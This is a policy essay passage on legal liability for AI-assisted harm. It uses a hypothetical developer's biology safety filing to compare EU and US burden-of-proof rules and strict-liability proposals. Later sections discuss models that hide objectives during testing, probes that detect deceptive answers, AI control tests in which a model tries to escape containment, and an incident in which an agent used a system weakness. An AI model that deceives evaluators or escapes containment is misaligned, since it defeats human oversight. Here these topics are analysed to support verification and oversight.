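If the court finds a defect and the injury is typical of that defect, it presumes that the defect caused the injury. If complicated technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, causation or both, as long as the neighbour shows that what they are trying to prove is likely. Larch can rebut any of these presumptions, but the directive doesn't specify how much evidence that takes. None of them favours Larch for having filed a safety report.

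The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Someone Alder's screener rejected because of their sex could not claim compensation under it, because discrimination alone doesn't count as damage. A separate proposal on AI liability would have made it easier to get evidence in such cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

In the United States, the neighbour could sue for negligence and would have to prove that Larch failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the infection. Larch would point out that it had followed its own safety framework. A court would normally treat this as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof of it, because a company or even a whole industry can have low standards.

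The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 appeals court decision. Two tugs without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held these tugs' owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Similarly, a jury could find that Larch should have run a trial with novices, even though its framework promised only a multiple-choice exam and other developers did no more. Illinois's SB 3444 would have changed this for the largest disasters by making compliance a condition of a liability shield.

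If Larch broke its framework, that would usually be evidence against it, but again wouldn't settle the case. The neighbour might get further in California, where courts presume that someone was careless if they broke a statute and caused the kind of injury it is meant to prevent, to the kind of person it is meant to protect. SB 53 requires Larch to follow its framework, so the neighbour could argue that this presumption applies, though a court might decide that SB 53 is about disclosure and not personal injury.

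In an American court, the neighbour could demand documents and question Larch's staff under oath, usually after the judge has refused to dismiss the case. This may produce as much evidence as the attorney general's subpoena, but the neighbour also needs experts to interpret it. A study like the university group's could cost about as much as the neighbour hopes to win, so a lawyer who works for a share of the damages might decline the case. If a thousand people had the same injury, they could split the cost.

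### One infection under three rules

The neighbour's chances depend heavily on who must prove whether the model gave material help. A legislature could make the neighbour disprove Larch's report, make Larch prove it, or make Larch prove it only if Larch withholds evidence. The table shows who wins on this point.

| Evidence in court | Neighbour must disprove the report | Larch must prove the report | Larch must prove it only if it withholds evidence |
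|---|---|---|---|
| Larch discloses a trial in which the model clearly helped novices | Neighbour | Neighbour | Neighbour |
| Larch discloses everything, and the evidence is even | Larch | Neighbour | Larch |
| Larch withholds its trial, and neither side has other good evidence | Larch | Neighbour | Neighbour |
| Larch never ran a trial, and neither side has other good evidence | Larch | Neighbour | Larch |

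Suppose Larch has trial records that would give the neighbour a 70% chance of winning the €2 million. Without the records, the neighbour has a 10% chance if they have to disprove the report. Larch would then lose €1.4 million on average by disclosing the records and €200,000 by withholding them, so it has good reason to argue that they are irrelevant or secret. Under the third rule, Larch would lose almost the whole €2 million by withholding them, so it does better to hand them over.

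The EU directive mostly follows the third rule, but American federal courts follow it only in part. If a party loses electronic records it should have kept, a judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to it only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. Larch might escape the presumption by showing that it was merely careless.

The third rule is weakest in the last row of the table, because a company that never ran the trial has nothing to withhold. Making Larch prove its report in every case would remove the advantage of not running the trial, but Larch would then sometimes pay for an infection that the amateur caused using a textbook. The directive's rule on excessive difficulty is a compromise, since the neighbour must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely. If the law also required the trial, Larch would either have results to disclose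 or have broken the law, and under the directive that breach could lead the court to presume a defect.

### Liability without a dispute about care

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, proposes a model law in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that would make most of a developer's filing irrelevant to liability. The institute argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see." Its law would therefore make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect.

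The threshold is at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The proposal would not help a single infected neighbour. But if a terrorist used Larch's model to make a pathogen that killed 150 people, the victims' families could recover damages even if Larch had followed its framework perfectly and honestly believed its report.

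Strict liability also removes one of Larch's reasons for not running the trial, since Larch would owe the same amount whether or not it knew of the danger. But the families would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Larch would answer that the terrorist could have made the pathogen without the model, which is very close to its original claim that the model gives no material help, so the dispute over the filing would become a dispute over causation. The proposal also does nothing about a false filing until people have been harmed.

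### What outside tests can establish

The challengers discussed so far have trouble getting evidence or paying for it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that for some claims the usual tests would not be enough even with good access. They distinguish between showing that a model has an ability and showing that it lacks a hidden property, such as a secret objective. Testers can show an ability by getting the model to use it. But a model that hides an objective during the test can leave exactly the same record as a model without one, and more tests of the same kind don't distinguish them.

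Larch's biology claim is between these cases. A well-run trial in which novices do much better with the model is good evidence that the claim is false, but a trial in which they do no better is weaker evidence that it is true. Suppose 300 novices attempt a task with the model's help and all of them fail. This supports, with 95% confidence, the conclusion that fewer than 1% of similar novices would succeed. But if 10,000 such people tried, a success rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 successes. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test and that real users are no more skilled than the novices.

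Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other instruments, and found that they tend to rely on evidence that outside verifiers can't currently reproduce. They rate this gap as severe for SB 53 and partial for the EU's rules on models with systemic risk. They checked only four of the 21 against the primary texts, and acknowledge that their ratings depend partly on what access they think verifiers should have. Their title overstates what some laws require. SB 53, for example, requires Larch to summarise its risk assessments, but not to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can comply with a law without proving the underlying claim.

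They want evaluators to add evidence from inside the model. A linear probe, for example, is a simple statistical test that uses the model's internal activity to predict its behaviour, such as whether an answer is deceptive. Evaluators can also disable or replace parts of that activity to see whether the behaviour changes, and compare the model before and after its safety training. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

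Those figures would be less impressive if deception were rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 answers are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so fewer than one in eleven flagged answers would be deceptive. The probe might still help choose which answers a person should read, but a flag wouldn't prove in court that a particular answer was deceptive.

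Under the proposed pilot scheme, the developer would make a narrow claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons in a stated setting. An independent verifier would try to reproduce the evidence on secured computers, against minimum scores that the developer could not lower, and would publish the result even if the evidence could not be reproduced. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). They don't think the full procedure is practical yet for frontier models, so it could not settle a dispute about Larch's model.

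Defenders of ordinary testing argue that regulators accept incomplete evidence about aircraft and medical devices, so they can do the same for AI. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail better than how AI fails, and that physics limits the conditions in which aircraft fly. Their argument is strong when the concern is hidden objectives, but it matters less in a lawsuit like the neighbour's, where a judge needs to decide only whether something is more likely than not. The Boeing 737 MAX also shows that officials can seriously misjudge even a well-understood kind of product when they don't test the maker's assumptions.

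Other critics think the methods for looking inside models are too immature, and that officials might come to trust a probe as uncritically as they now trust a chart in a model card. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They would require several methods to agree and, if the pilot failed, have governments ask developers for narrower claims. They also cite an exercise in which teams with interpretability tools were better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without access to its data. The teams differed in access as well as tools, so the exercise can't show how much the tools contributed.

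This limits how far legislators can shift the burden of proof. If a law made Larch prove that its model had no hidden objectives, no current test would satisfy the law. Officials would have to keep the model off the market or start accepting weaker proof. Legislators could instead ask Larch to prove something that an outsider can test, for example, that trained testers with full access for a month could not get the model to complete specified tasks.

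Another approach, AI control, tests whether the developer's safeguards would contain a model even if it had bad objectives. Testers can try to get out of the environment themselves, or have a model try. This doesn't reveal the model's objectives, and safeguards that hold against today's testers may fail against a more capable model. But an outsider without access to the model can sometimes show that containment has failed. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems before it knew whose models were responsible, and Services Australia needed only its own server to confirm the weakness that OpenAI's agent had used.
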